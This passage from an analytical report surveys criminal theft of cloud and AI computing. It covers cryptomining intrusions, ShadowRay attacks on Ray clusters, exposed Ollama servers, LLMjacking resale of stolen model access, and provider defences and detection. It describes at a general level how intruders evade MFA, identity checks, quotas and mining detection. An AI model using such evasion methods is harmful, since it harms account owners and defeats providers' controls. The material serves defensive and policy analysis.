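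The 86% means that 43 of the 50 machines had mined cryptocurrency. Some machines did several things, such as mining and scanning the internet for other targets, so the categories add up to more than 100%. Google Cloud found leaked credentials behind only 4% of these break-ins. Weak or missing passwords accounted for 48% and flaws in customer-installed software for 26%. In 58% of the mining cases for which Google had timings, the mining software arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in, so those attacks were probably automated. Much of the 86% therefore describes automated attacks on individual, badly protected machines. An attacker who gets into one machine can't necessarily start others, unlike the intruder in the AWS campaign.

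The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Google Cloud's *H2 2024 Threat Horizons Report* (2024). The sample for the first half of 2024 may have included only 17 intrusions, because the four percentages in Google's chart (58.8%, 23.5%, 11.8% and 5.9%) match 10, 4, 2 and 1 cases out of 17. This is a guess, since a sample of any multiple of 17 could give the same percentages. With only 17 intrusions, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points in either direction, and the drop from 65% to 58.8% would be too small to distinguish from chance.

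The series stops at Google Cloud's *H1 2025 Threat Horizons Report* (2025). Its chart for the second half of 2024 mostly shows intermediate steps in an intrusion, such as trying to move from one system to another (62.2%) or looking for private keys (13.7%). Intruders who took these steps may have gone on to mine cryptocurrency. The report also describes a campaign in spring 2024 in which attackers broke into poorly protected databases to mine Monero, and mentions a group that Google calls TRIPLESTRENGTH, which ran up charges on victims' billing accounts.

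Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) has the latest figures, in which data theft was the aim in 73% of Mandiant's cases. Another 5% involved the use of the victim's resources, though Google's examples are of phishing, not mining, and 4% fell under "other". Even if every case in those two categories had involved mining, it would account for only 9% of cases.

These figures don't show that mining fell from 59% to 9% or less in a year and a half, because companies hire Mandiant for serious incidents, and a company that finds a miner on a server may just delete it. The Mandiant cases also cover software hosted by other companies, such as customer databases, where an intruder can steal a lot of data but has no machines to mine on. Google saw plenty of mining on its own cloud in the same period. In several incidents, attackers installed Monero miners within about 48 hours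 of the announcement of a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

Attackers have also changed how they get into Google Cloud, which may affect how much computing they can take. Weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1% of entries in the first half of 2025 and 27.2% in the second, while software flaws rose from 2.9% to 44.5%. Google thinks that better default settings and protection for credentials may have pushed attackers towards software flaws. An attacker who gets in through a flaw in a website typically controls only the machine that runs it at first, and has to find credentials there before starting more machines. If the change lasts, the average break-in might yield less computing than before. But Google does not publish the number of break-ins, so the total amount of computing taken could still have grown.

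## Do criminals reach the hardware and models that AI runs on?

Criminals have broken into clusters of Nvidia A100s, powerful chips that companies use for AI, and they sell stolen access to commercial AI models. In the best-documented cases they used the hardware mainly to mine cryptocurrency, and no one seems to have published a count of the AI chips they held. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks, including Oligo Security, Sysdig and CrowdStrike. Counts that outsiders can repeat are more trustworthy and tend to be much lower.

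### Why Ray clusters took orders from strangers

Ray is free software that spreads a computing job over many machines. A company with an AI model too big for one computer can install Ray on a group of machines, called a cluster, and use them almost as if they were one. One machine, the head node, receives each job and hands out the work to the rest.

For years, Ray's head node did not check who was sending a job. Google Cloud explains that anyone whose request reached it could make it run any code. Ray is designed to run code on request, and its developers expected users to keep strangers out by other means, such as a firewall. Ray's security guidance makes whoever installs the software responsible for this. But many companies set up Ray from ready-made templates, and according to Oligo Security, some of these exposed the cluster's control page, or dashboard, to the internet.

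Security researchers reported the missing check as a vulnerability in 2023. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, replied that it was a feature and did not change it. The U.S. government's vulnerability database still marks the entry, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, as disputed. Oligo argues that this label kept users from hearing about the problem, because many scanning tools skip disputed flaws.

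Ray clusters can now require a secret token, similar to a password, with every request (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*). The token was optional at first. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 requires it by default for clusters on a single computer, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Older installations stay open until someone upgrades them or puts them behind a firewall.

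The Ray clusters that attackers took over had no access controls to defeat. The attackers' success is good evidence of how much AI hardware people leave unprotected, but we can't infer much from it about how well a working control would resist attack.

### What the intruders found and used

Oligo reported the first campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of clusters that intruders had broken into, some with traces going back to 5 September 2023. The victims included medical companies, video analytics firms and universities, and most of the machines had graphics processors. Most of the clusters that Oligo reported to their owners contained either mining software or a hidden connection through which the intruder could send more commands. One of the intruders' mining accounts ranked 148th out of 3,216 in its pool, which confirms that some of the machines mined for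 the intruders but does not show how much.

Oligo also estimated that the machines that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. It is unclear whether this was the cost of buying them or of renting them for a year. At the highest rental price Oligo quotes, $858,480 a year per machine, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate covers machines that intruders might have been able to use, so it is not comparable with the $5.4 million of computing that Ho Jun Jia got from AWS and Google.

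Criminals were still exploiting the same weakness in late 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), another report from Oligo, describes a different group that was breaking into Ray clusters that November and may have started in September 2024. The group kept going after the online accounts it used to distribute its software were removed. It particularly wanted clusters with A100s, which cost $3 to $4 an hour each to rent, and it got into at least one.

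Lumelsky and Elbaz saw 23.9 GB of one graphics processor's memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed the chip as idle, and they concluded that the intruders were hiding a miner there. This is weak evidence by itself, because an AI model that the owner had loaded but was not using would look much the same. But the researchers also saw significant use of graphics processors on several hijacked clusters, and in the second half of the campaign the intruders added a miner designed for graphics processors. The intruders therefore probably used some AI chips, though the number is unknown.

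The group's software counted a cluster's processors and graphics processors and requested 60% of them from Ray, probably so that the owner would not notice. On one cluster of more than a thousand machines, the researchers found processors running at 100% on 60% of the cluster, rather than at 60% on every machine. On several other clusters, they found processor use of 99%. If the first cluster was typical, an intruder who took 1,000 machines got the full use of about 600.

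That cluster is the largest one for which the researchers give a price. Renting it would have cost between $3 million and $4 million a year, which sounds like a great deal of AI hardware but probably wasn't:

- $4 million divided by 1,000 machines is $4,000 per machine per year, or about 46 cents an hour;
- one A100 at $3 an hour costs $26,280 a year;
- so $4 million would rent at most about 152 A100s, with nothing left over for the other machines.

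Most of the thousand machines must have been ordinary servers without an A100. Even if the intruders had used the whole cluster for a year, the computing they took would have been worth less than what Ho took in about three months.

The intruders also made poor use of the AI chips they reached, because they mostly mined Monero, which suits ordinary processors. Several groups broke into some of the same clusters, and the scripts that Lumelsky and Elbaz examined shut down rival miners and blocked their access to mining pools. Adding up what each group claimed to hold would therefore count some machines more than once.

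MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, relies on Oligo's research, and a summary by the security company Wiz appears to do the same, so neither independently confirms Oligo's account. Anyscale acknowledged reports of malicious activity on some badly configured clusters and released a tool for checking them. The best independent evidence comes from TXOne Networks, another security company, which recorded 803 attempts to exploit the flaw in the last three months of 2025, from several different botnets. This evidence makes it fairly clear that criminals were attacking Ray clusters in earnest, but the figures for how many clusters they took over, and how large those were, come only from Oligo.

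Criminals had reached large research computers years earlier. In May 2020 several European supercomputing centres, including the one in Edinburgh that ran Britain's national research machine, cut off their users after intruders broke in. The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, reported that a group was mining Monero on academic machines, although it is not clear that mining was the aim at every affected centre. Unlike the Ray clusters, these computers had access controls, but the intruders got past them by logging in with researchers' stolen credentials.

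### How many AI servers can strangers reach?

Lumelsky and Elbaz write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The number comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and is at best a count of exposed machines. The researchers acknowledge that some were honeypots, which are decoys that defenders set up to study attackers, and that only "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised. They don't say how large that portion was.

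Another company's scan gave a far lower figure for the time of the first campaign. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 machines with an exposed Ray dashboard on 28 March 2024, when Oligo was writing of thousands of compromised servers. Both figures may be right, because a cluster has one dashboard but can have dozens of machines, so 315 dashboards could easily give access to thousands of machines. That doesn't explain the 2025 figure, because the more than 200,000 instances on Oligo's map are dashboards. Both counts can be right only if the number of exposed dashboards grew more than 600-fold in twenty months.

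Decoys may account for much of the difference. In *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, Baines examined about 240,000 apparent servers for Confluence, a program that companies use to share documents, and concluded that at most 4,000 were real. If the count of 230,000 Ray clusters were inflated to the same degree, the true number would be about 3,800. Baines did not study Ray, so this is only an illustration, but a few thousand real clusters would fit the other evidence much better.

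Researchers have studied another program, Ollama, much more carefully. People use it to run language models on their own machines. It has no built-in password. The ordinary installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but another common installation method opens it to the network. A stranger who finds such a server can use it for free.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, looked up 15 AI programs in FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan. On 20 April 2025 they found 320,102 exposed services, including 155,423 Ollama servers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, contacted addresses directly. They tried the whole IPv4 range, the older and still most common set of internet addresses, every day for a year and counted only those that answered as an Ollama server should. Their highest daily count was 16,821,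 on 25 April 2025, five days after the FOFA search.

The table compares these counts and adds ComfyUI, a program for generating images, which both Hou and colleagues and Censys have counted.

| Software | Higher count of exposed servers | Lower count |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | over 230,000 (November 2025) | 315 (March 2024) |
| Ollama | 155,423 (20 April 2025) | 16,821 (25 April 2025) |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 (20 April 2025) | over 1,000 (2026) |

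Only the Ollama counts are close enough in time to compare fairly, and the index's count is nine times as high. Such search engines probably keep listing some servers after they go offline, and they may list decoys or servers that strangers can't use. The lower count could miss some servers, because Xu and colleagues scanned from a single location and checked only Ollama's usual port. It could also include decoys that gave the right answer. The lower count is still the best available, because they describe their method in full and have released summary data and their analysis code.

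Their daily scans over a year found an average of 13,254 open Ollama servers a day, but 152,137 different addresses appeared at least once. About a quarter of these appeared on a single day, and half appeared on no more than five days. Another 10.3% appeared on at least 90 days, which pulls the average up to about 32 days per address. Addresses don't match servers exactly, because a server may change its address and seem to disappear. Somebody looking for open servers could have found roughly 10,000 to 17,000 at any time that year, but far fewer that stayed available for months.

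Exposure also doesn't seem to be declining. The daily count was 53% higher at the end of the year than at the start. Xu and colleagues looked at servers affected by five known flaws in Ollama and found that owners had installed a fixed version at 2.9% of the addresses at most. If Ray's users are equally slow to update, its new token requirement will mainly protect new clusters.

None of these counts shows how powerful the machines are, since Ollama can run on a laptop. Cloud and hosting companies own the networks with the most exposed servers, so many of those servers are probably rented, but a cheap rented server often has no graphics processor. Counts of vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, might be a better guide to powerful hardware. Hou and colleagues found 6,077 exposed vLLM services, though this figure comes from the same index that gave such a high count for Ollama.

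ComfyUI servers are also more likely to have good hardware, because generating images is slow without a graphics processor. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes a campaign in which the attackers' software continuously searched the major cloud providers for ComfyUI servers that had no password. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers used the servers they captured to mine the cryptocurrencies Monero and Conflux and to relay internet traffic. Over 1,000 servers were exposed, but the attackers presumably captured fewer than that.

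### Stealing access to paid models

Most people who use the leading commercial models have no direct access to the hardware. They send requests to the provider and pay for the answers. LLMjackers send requests too, but with somebody else's credentials. In the case Brucato described, the thieves got the credentials from a badly maintained website.

A thief can sell access to many stolen accounts through a relay and manage them all in one place, as Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* explains. The buyers never see the credentials, so they can't take them and stop paying. If a victim shuts down one account, the thief can send the requests through another.

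At the time, some cloud providers made customers apply before they could use a model. Brucato found that approval usually came quickly and called the requirement "more of a speed bump". Later in 2024, Sysdig saw thieves turning on models that the victim had never activated, according to CyberInsider. A company that had never used AI could therefore get a large AI bill.

The size of that bill is harder to establish. Sysdig called its figure of $46,000 a day a "worst-case scenario". A later figure of more than $100,000 a day, for a more expensive model, also seems to be a potential cost rather than an observed one. Sysdig did observe usage, and recorded over 85,000 requests to models on AWS on the busiest day, 11 July 2024. Those requests would have to average about $1.18 each to cost $100,000. That seems high because most were for role-play conversations, although long conversations with an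 expensive model can become costly.

The latest well-described case, from May 2026, is much more intense. A thief used a stolen cloud identity to send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, according to CrowdStrike findings reported in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026). The cloud service at first refused the thief access to the AI models, so the thief obtained temporary credentials with more permissions. CrowdStrike thinks many requests came from the thief's customers, because they varied in length and went to several models in several regions. If so, the thief had customers ready to use a new account as soon as it became available.

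Then the provider's rate limit took effect. Under the quota in Brucato's calculation, two minutes of use across four regions would have allowed 4 million tokens, or 20 per request, about one sentence. This victim must have had a much larger quota, or many of the requests were tiny or failed. CrowdStrike did not publish the final bill. It reports that crime aimed at cloud systems rose by 171% in a year, but without the underlying numbers this percentage doesn't show how much computing power criminals took.

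In December 2024 Microsoft sued a business that resold access to its AI services, and in February 2025 it named four alleged members of the network, which it calls Storm-2139. They lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the network used customers' credentials that had leaked publicly to enter the services, altered what the services would do, and sold the access along with instructions for making harmful images. Some members built the tools and others supplied them to buyers, who could generate the images without the skill to steal access themselves.

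Exposed servers may supply the same market. The security company Pillar Security recorded about 35,000 attack sessions on its decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026, and attributed them to an operation it named Bizarre Bazaar that resold AI access. Decoy sessions show how hard criminals are looking for servers, but not how many real ones they found or how much computing those servers did for them.

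### Control of a machine compared with access to a model

An intruder who controls a machine can install any model that fits on it, including one that nobody sells. Many good models are free to download, and someone with the weights can retrain a model so that it stops refusing requests. No AI company reads the prompts or can cut off the service. The machine's owner can cut it off, but has to notice the intruder first.

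A thief with stolen model access still depends on the provider, which handles every request and can refuse some, limit the rate or close the account. The provider also keeps the weights, although some people use false accounts to collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them. But the thief can use a leading commercial model without finding or maintaining any hardware. Someone who has been banned by a provider or lives in a country under sanctions would probably prefer this to a weaker free model on a hijacked server. Sysdig found one such user, a Russian who used stolen credentials to get help with educational projects from Claude, Anthropic's model.

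An exposed Ollama server falls somewhere between the two. Anyone who can reach it can make it download and run a different model, and no AI company sees the prompts. But they can't use the machine for anything else without exploiting another flaw, and the model has to fit on the owner's hardware.

Hijacked Ray clusters are the most useful for running large models, because their owners have already set up the machines to share one job. An intruder may also find a model there. Lumelsky and Elbaz found a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and data on one server. Oligo found OpenAI login tokens on clusters hijacked in the first campaign, so a single break-in could give an intruder both hardware and access to a commercial model.

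Mining is probably not the most profitable use of such a cluster. Charles Parks earned less than 30 cents from mining for each dollar of cloud computing he used. A thief would earn more by renting out a stolen A100 at half the market price, if customers were willing to rely on a machine that might disappear at any moment. LLMjackers have already found customers who accept that risk, because someone who loses access in the middle of a conversation can send the question again. A customer training a model would lose all progress since the last saved copy, so thieves may find it harder to rent out hardware than to sell access to models.

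## How do providers keep non-payers and thieves out?

Providers keep many non-payers out by making an account cost more than a miner could earn from it, and by giving new customers very little computing power until someone reviews them. Neither measure does much to stop a thief who logs in as an existing customer. Identity checks also seem weak against a well-funded organisation, since one commercial network kept more than 20,000 false accounts open at once.

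Providers rarely publish how many bad sign-ups they turn away, so the evidence on each control is mostly about its failures.

### Cards, phone numbers and deposits

New customers usually have to provide a payment card. Google Cloud requires a card or another payment method for its free trial, and Akamai has a similar rule for its $100 credit. Google's trial gives $300 of credit for up to 90 days to people who have never paid for the service or had the trial before. Even if the provider never charges the card, the card is a rough way to tell customers apart, because most people have only a few cards.

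GitLab, which hosts software projects, began checking payment cards after cryptocurrency miners started using its free computing. Like several competitors, it offers continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and tests a program each time its developers change it. The service has to run whatever code a user submits, which may include mining software. From 17 May 2021, GitLab required new free users to provide a valid card before using its machines (GitLab, 2021). It tested each card with a one-dollar authorization that it never collected. GitLab called the measure imperfect and expected it only to make abuse harder and more expensive.

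The check helped for a few months. By September, mining was increasing again and some miners seemed to be using one card to validate many accounts, according to a GitLab staff proposal, *Add "Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse by storing non-identifying credit card*. GitLab's abuse team couldn't see which accounts shared a card. The proposal was to store the last four digits, the card type and the time of the check, which would take one engineer about a month to build. Four digits have only 10,000 combinations, so by themselves they would also link the accounts of honest users who have no connection to each other.

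Even a rule of one card per account is only a modest obstacle. Leafcloud, a small cloud provider, explains in *Why charge a deposit on a free cloud trial?* that some services let people create unlimited disposable cards, and others supply temporary phone numbers for text-message checks. Leafcloud could check more characteristics of each user, but it expects fraudsters to learn to imitate those too, and broader checks would block more honest people.

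Leafcloud therefore asks for a refundable deposit larger than a miner could earn in a month. It calculated that one of its big virtual machines could mine at most $3.48 of Monero a month. Another cloud company, Fly.io, tried a minimum charge of $5 a month for new customers. In the forum thread *Free tier is dead?*, a staff member quoted the company's explanation that charging a card prevents most large-scale abuse and that abusive users are "surprisingly loathe to pay even $5". Leafcloud's figure suggests a reason, since a miner who paid $5 for a machine like that would lose money.

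Fly.io also learned more from charging a card than from just checking it, because its payment company rates how trustworthy each charge looks. Fraudulent cards are hard to keep working, too. The company dropped the minimum after about five months, when it had better tools against abuse, but still required a card.

These small charges work because mining earns so little. A deposit set just above mining earnings probably wouldn't deter someone who wants the computing power itself.

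Among honest users, a card requirement mainly burdens those who have no card or don't want to share one, such as students and hobbyists. A student was among those who objected in GitLab's forum thread *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*. One suggestion in the thread was to give everyone 60 minutes of computing a month and raise it to 400 for people who provided a card. That would have let people try the service before providing a card, but it would also have given miners 60 free minutes a month for every account they opened.

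### The end of free computing

Other companies reduced or withdrew their free offers. The main announcements came from Travis CI (*The new pricing model for travis-ci.com*, 2020), GitHub (2021), Docker (2021) and Heroku (2022). Travis CI and GitHub offer continuous integration, Docker distributes packaged software and Heroku hosts applications.

| Company | Announcement | What the company did | Reason it gave |
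|---|---|---|---|
| Travis CI | 2 November 2020 | Cut free use for public projects to a single allowance of about 1,000 minutes | Miners and operators of Tor, an anonymity network |
| GitHub | 22 April 2021 | Made project members approve automated runs by first-time contributors | Mining |
| GitLab | 17 May 2021 | Began asking new free users for a card | Mining |
| Docker | 7 June 2021 | Ended free automated builds from 18 June | Mining |
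| Heroku | 25 August 2022 | Ended free plans from 28 November | "Fraud and abuse" |

The first four changes came during or soon after a steep rise in cryptocurrency prices. According to LayerCI's *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, the total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021. LayerCI ran a continuous integration service, and it describes one user who set up a GitHub project that changed itself every hour so that four other services would test it and run a miner each time. At the mined coin's peak price, this earned $77 a month. Another user earned about $2.50 a month from each copy of a miner, and LayerCI estimated that 60 copies would match a full-time wage in Vietnam.

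Closing accounts did little to discourage people like this. Docker deactivated about 10,000 accounts for mining by the end of April 2021, and about 2,200 more miners appeared the following week. At that rate, new miners would have replaced the closed accounts in less than five weeks.

Anyone could propose a change to somebody else's public project on GitHub, and GitHub would automatically test it, so miners proposed changes that contained mining code. GitHub might then block the project's owner. GitHub kept the service free but required a project member to approve a newcomer's test run before it started, and directed penalties at the account that had proposed the change. In July 2021 it gave project owners more say over when newcomers needed approval. Approving runs takes volunteers' time, and the control doesn't stop people from mining in their own projects, as LayerCI's user did.

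Heroku said its staff were spending an "extraordinary amount of effort" on abuse of the free plans, though it did not mention mining. It also said it wanted to concentrate on customers running important applications, so it may have had commercial reasons as well. But the abuse was large, since the PurpleUrchin group alone had opened more than 100,000 accounts there.

Withdrawing a free offer stops people from abusing that offer, but its effect on the total amount of mining is hard to measure. DevClass' *Not a complete, er, Travis-ty* reported that Travis CI said it was confident its changes had brought abuse under control. GitLab's director of engineering, Wayne Haber, told The Daily Swig that the scale of abuse rises and falls with the companies' countermeasures and the value of the coins. Abuse may therefore fall after a new control mainly because the coins lost value.

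Honest developers lost a lot of build time under Travis CI's new allowance, which did not renew. EPICS (2020), a project that makes free software for controlling scientific equipment, calculated that building its main program once could take about 190 minutes, so the allowance would cover five builds. Projects could apply for more, but Travis CI decided case by case.

### Quotas and who can raise them

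Once someone has an account, the quota limits how much computing it can supply. The most a thief can take is:

machines allowed at once × price per hour × hours until someone stops them

A new account has a small quota, so the loss is small even if the customer turns out to be a fraud. *Cloud shadows* (Pranavahebbar, 2025), a post on a Microsoft security blog, notes that the default quota in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, is zero for the "N-series", its machines with graphics processors. Akamai doesn't offer graphics processors on its trial credit. A default of zero is a much stronger control than a default of one, which a fraudster could get around by opening a thousand accounts to get a thousand chips. With a default of zero, extra accounts provide no chips until the provider approves an increase.

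A provider can't do much to protect an established customer by cutting its large quota, because the customer needs the capacity. Suppose a provider has approved a new customer for eight A100s and a large company for 1,000, and each chip rents for $3 an hour. A thief could run up $576 a day on the new customer's account and $72,000 a day on the company's, less whatever the company was using itself.

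Microsoft found in 2023 that intruders in its cloud most often abused the T4, V100 and A100 graphics processors, all of which belong to the N-series. If the default quota for that series was already zero then, the intruders must have either found accounts with approved quotas or got the quotas raised.

An account takeover cost the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) nearly $500,000 in Azure charges, according to SC Media's *USAID subjected to cryptojacking, documents reveal*. Intruders guessed the password of an administrator's account that the agency used for testing, created another account from it and began mining cryptocurrency. The USAID figure is a better measure of the cost of a takeover than the $300,000 Microsoft reported, because it clearly concerns one victim.

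Customers can reduce the risk by giving up quota they don't use, as Microsoft recommends, but a company that suddenly needs more machines then has to ask for them and wait. Quotas may also apply separately in each region where a provider has data centres, and Microsoft often saw intruders use up the quota in one region and move to the next.

Providers also review requests to raise a quota. Microsoft considers such a request risky for an intruder because it may draw attention, and its investigators treat unexpected increases as one of the first signs of theft. Even so, in a campaign that Microsoft began tracking in June 2025, an intruder used stolen accounts to file support tickets requesting increases, one of them for 960 processor cores across several regions. It is unclear whether Microsoft granted these requests. Pranavahebbar advises customers to treat quota "as a credit limit" and set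 alerts for sudden large use.

A reviewer can only judge the story and records a customer provides. Charles Parks got his limits raised by inventing a training company, and Ho Jun Jia got his raised by using a rich man's identity.

### Protecting real customers' credentials

Quotas can't do much to protect large customers, so their main protection is keeping thieves from logging in as them. In Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026), a review of published incidents, every intruder who got past the edge of a cloud system used valid accounts and abused credentials.

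The best-known defence is to require a second factor, such as a code on the customer's phone, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. In nearly all the computing thefts Microsoft investigated, the accounts had no second factor. USAID introduced one only after its loss. These cases are good evidence that thieves take unprotected accounts, but weaker evidence about what would happen if every account were protected. A thief with a long list of passwords can skip the accounts that ask for a code. If every account asked for one, thieves would have more reason to look for ways around it.

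Such ways already exist. In the 2025 Azure campaign, the intruder got into some accounts by placing a fake page between the user and the real login, which can capture the proof that the user has passed the second check. The intruder got into others by guessing passwords. Microsoft's *Storm-2949 turned compromised identity into cloud-wide breach* (2026) describes an intruder who deceived people and abused the password reset process to steal files. The same access could have let the intruder start machines if the accounts had permission.

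Permissions limit the damage when a login fails to keep a thief out. The Storm-2949 intruder tried to add credentials to an application to keep access without the stolen accounts, but failed because the account they were using lacked permission to do so. Microsoft says the first account an intruder takes usually has more permissions than its owner needs. Removing the extra permissions costs little money, but staff then have to request access when they need to do something unusual.

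A second factor inconveniences people a little each time they log in, and many customers don't set one up if it's optional. It also doesn't help much when software logs in, because a program that starts machines at night can't read a code from a phone. Programs often use access keys instead. A key may keep working for years, and anyone who copies it can use it.

AWS recommends replacing long-lived keys with temporary credentials. If a key expires after an hour, a thief who finds it the next day can't use it. But the intruder in the campaign AWS discovered in November 2025 was mining within 10 minutes of getting in, so a thief who stole a newly issued key could start mining well before it expired. Expiry also doesn't help if the thief can issue new credentials. In the May 2026 case of AI theft that CrowdStrike described, the thief used a stolen identity to get temporary credentials with more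 permissions than before.

Some providers also search public code for their customers' keys and restrict any they find, so they are racing thieves who run the same search. Researchers can time this race by publishing the key to an account they control and waiting for someone to misuse it. Such experiments measure speed better than losses, because a bait account normally has only a new customer's quota. They also don't cover keys stolen from developers' own computers, which no search of public code would find. Restricting a key can also disrupt a customer's legitimate work if their software still depends on it.

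In July 2026, GitHub also began holding automated runs it considers suspicious in public projects until someone with permission approves them through a logged-in web session, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). A thief who has stolen only a key can't give that approval, but one who controls the owner's login may be able to. GitHub has not published how often it holds harmless runs, so it is unclear how much the holds disrupt honest developers.

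### Would a legal duty to check identities help?

On 29 January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal rested mainly on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from October 2023 on AI. Both relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. That helps explain the proposal's focus on foreign customers.

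Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers, and would have had to make sure its foreign resellers had one too. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, providers would also have had to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department's export control bureau, BIS, compared the checks to those other industries already make. The proposal would also have let the government restrict particular foreign actors' access to American cloud services.

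The cloud proposal seems never to have become a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, listed it as not enacted in March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports on AI models. He had issued the 2021 order, which called for the identity checks, in his first term. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) concerns a separate draft on chip exports.

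 i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposal did not define the covered services coherently, gave too little guidance on what an adequate programme would be, and assumed that providers have customer information that they often lack. It wanted the department to develop industry-tested programmes against abuse first.

Judging by the largest known frauds, the rule would have had limited effect. Ho was a foreigner, but he opened his AWS account as an American and knew how to forge American driving licences. Parks was an American who used various names and companies. A careful document check might have caught either of them, but only if the provider had also applied it to people who claimed to be American. Account takeovers would have continued, because the real customer has already passed the check.

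### Twenty thousand false accounts

The best test of identity checks against a well-funded organisation comes from an AI company rather than a cloud provider. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so its rules were supposed to exclude these customers.

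Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

- over 13 million by MiniMax;
- over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI;
- over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, but Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it averaged at least 3,400 on each. It also used several types of account, which made it harder for Anthropic to see that the accounts were connected.

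According to Anthropic, the developers got around the sign-up checks by buying access from commercial resellers, which run large networks of false accounts and replace each one that gets banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. An organisation with no skill at identity fraud can therefore pay a business that specialises in it.

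Anthropic says that the networks most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three. Such programmes are meant to make access easier for people who may have little money or no company history, so stricter checks will probably also burden honest students and small firms.

The accusation comes from a competitor that also uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports. The three companies had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI, another American competitor, lent the accusation some support by telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, as Just Security reported. Anthropic has not published how many false sign-ups it blocked, so we can't tell from the 24,000 accounts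 what share of attempts succeeded.

This evidence shows that the resellers got past identity checks, but not that they avoided payment, since they may well have paid for much of what they used. They also obtained answers from a model, which a new customer can buy immediately. The same network would have more trouble getting graphics processors from a cloud provider with a default quota of zero, because the network would have to justify an increase for each account. It might do better to build up a few convincing companies and request large quotas for them.

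## How quickly is stolen capacity found and taken back?

Intruders in cloud accounts can lose access to the machines within hours if the provider or the customer is watching. If nobody is watching, or the provider mistakes them for a real customer who pays late, they can keep access for months, and some mining operations have run for years. These durations come from a few cases that were eventually discovered, so they probably make intruders look easier to catch than they are.

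### What gives mining away

A mining program has to keep contacting its pool to collect work and report results. Microsoft considers a connection from a cloud machine to any mining pool a strong sign of a break-in, and security software can look for these connections by comparing a machine's traffic with a list of known pool addresses. But some thieves put a relay, called a mining proxy, between their victims and the pool. As Akamai explains, the victim's network then shows only a connection to the proxy, so a list of pool addresses won't catch it.

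Mining software is also recognisable in a computer's memory. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* describes a service that searches the memory of customers' machines for patterns such as the fixed numbers a mining algorithm uses. A cruder sign is a processor that runs at full load day and night. When Akamai cut off a miner in its laboratory, the victim's processor use fell from 100% to zero. But heavy load is weak evidence by itself, because a long scientific calculation can keep a processor just as busy.

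An intruder in a cloud account may be easier to detect by how they start machines than by what the machines do. In one case Microsoft investigated, an intruder created machines with graphics processors in one region after another, all within three hours. The stolen user accounts had never created a machine, nobody in the customer's environment had used graphics processors, and the regions were unusual for the customer. Microsoft says thieves may stagger their orders a little but need many machines quickly to make a profit.

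Someone stealing computing power for a purpose other than mining might be in less of a hurry, so unusual orders would be a weaker sign of the theft. Pool addresses and memory patterns would not help detect it, because they are signs of mining rather than of theft in general.

Some warning signs appear before any mining starts. Google Cloud alerts customers of its paid security service when one of their keys turns up on GitHub, when a long-unused account becomes active, or when somebody changes a service through the anonymity network Tor. The bill is usually the last sign. The Cloud Security Alliance's *7 Cloud Security Lessons from the AWS Crypto Mining Campaign* notes that the harm is already under way by the time a cost alert appears.

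Google Cloud says attackers often start at night, on weekends or during holidays, when they expect fewer people to be watching. If a thief ran 100 A100s at $3 an hour each, the customer would owe $900 after three hours and $18,000 after a 60-hour weekend.

### What Amazon and Google offer

Amazon's detection service, GuardDuty, checks for contact with known mining addresses and for unusual account behavior, such as a login from a new network. Customers can also monitor what runs inside their machines by turning on an extra feature. A newer feature combines several signals into one critical alert, which should help because each signal may look harmless on its own.

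AWS engineers first recognised the November 2025 mining campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts. A customer who could see only its own account could not have made that comparison. AWS says it quickly alerted the customers, but it has not published how quickly, or how long the customers then took to remove the miners. Its announcement also promotes a service it sells.

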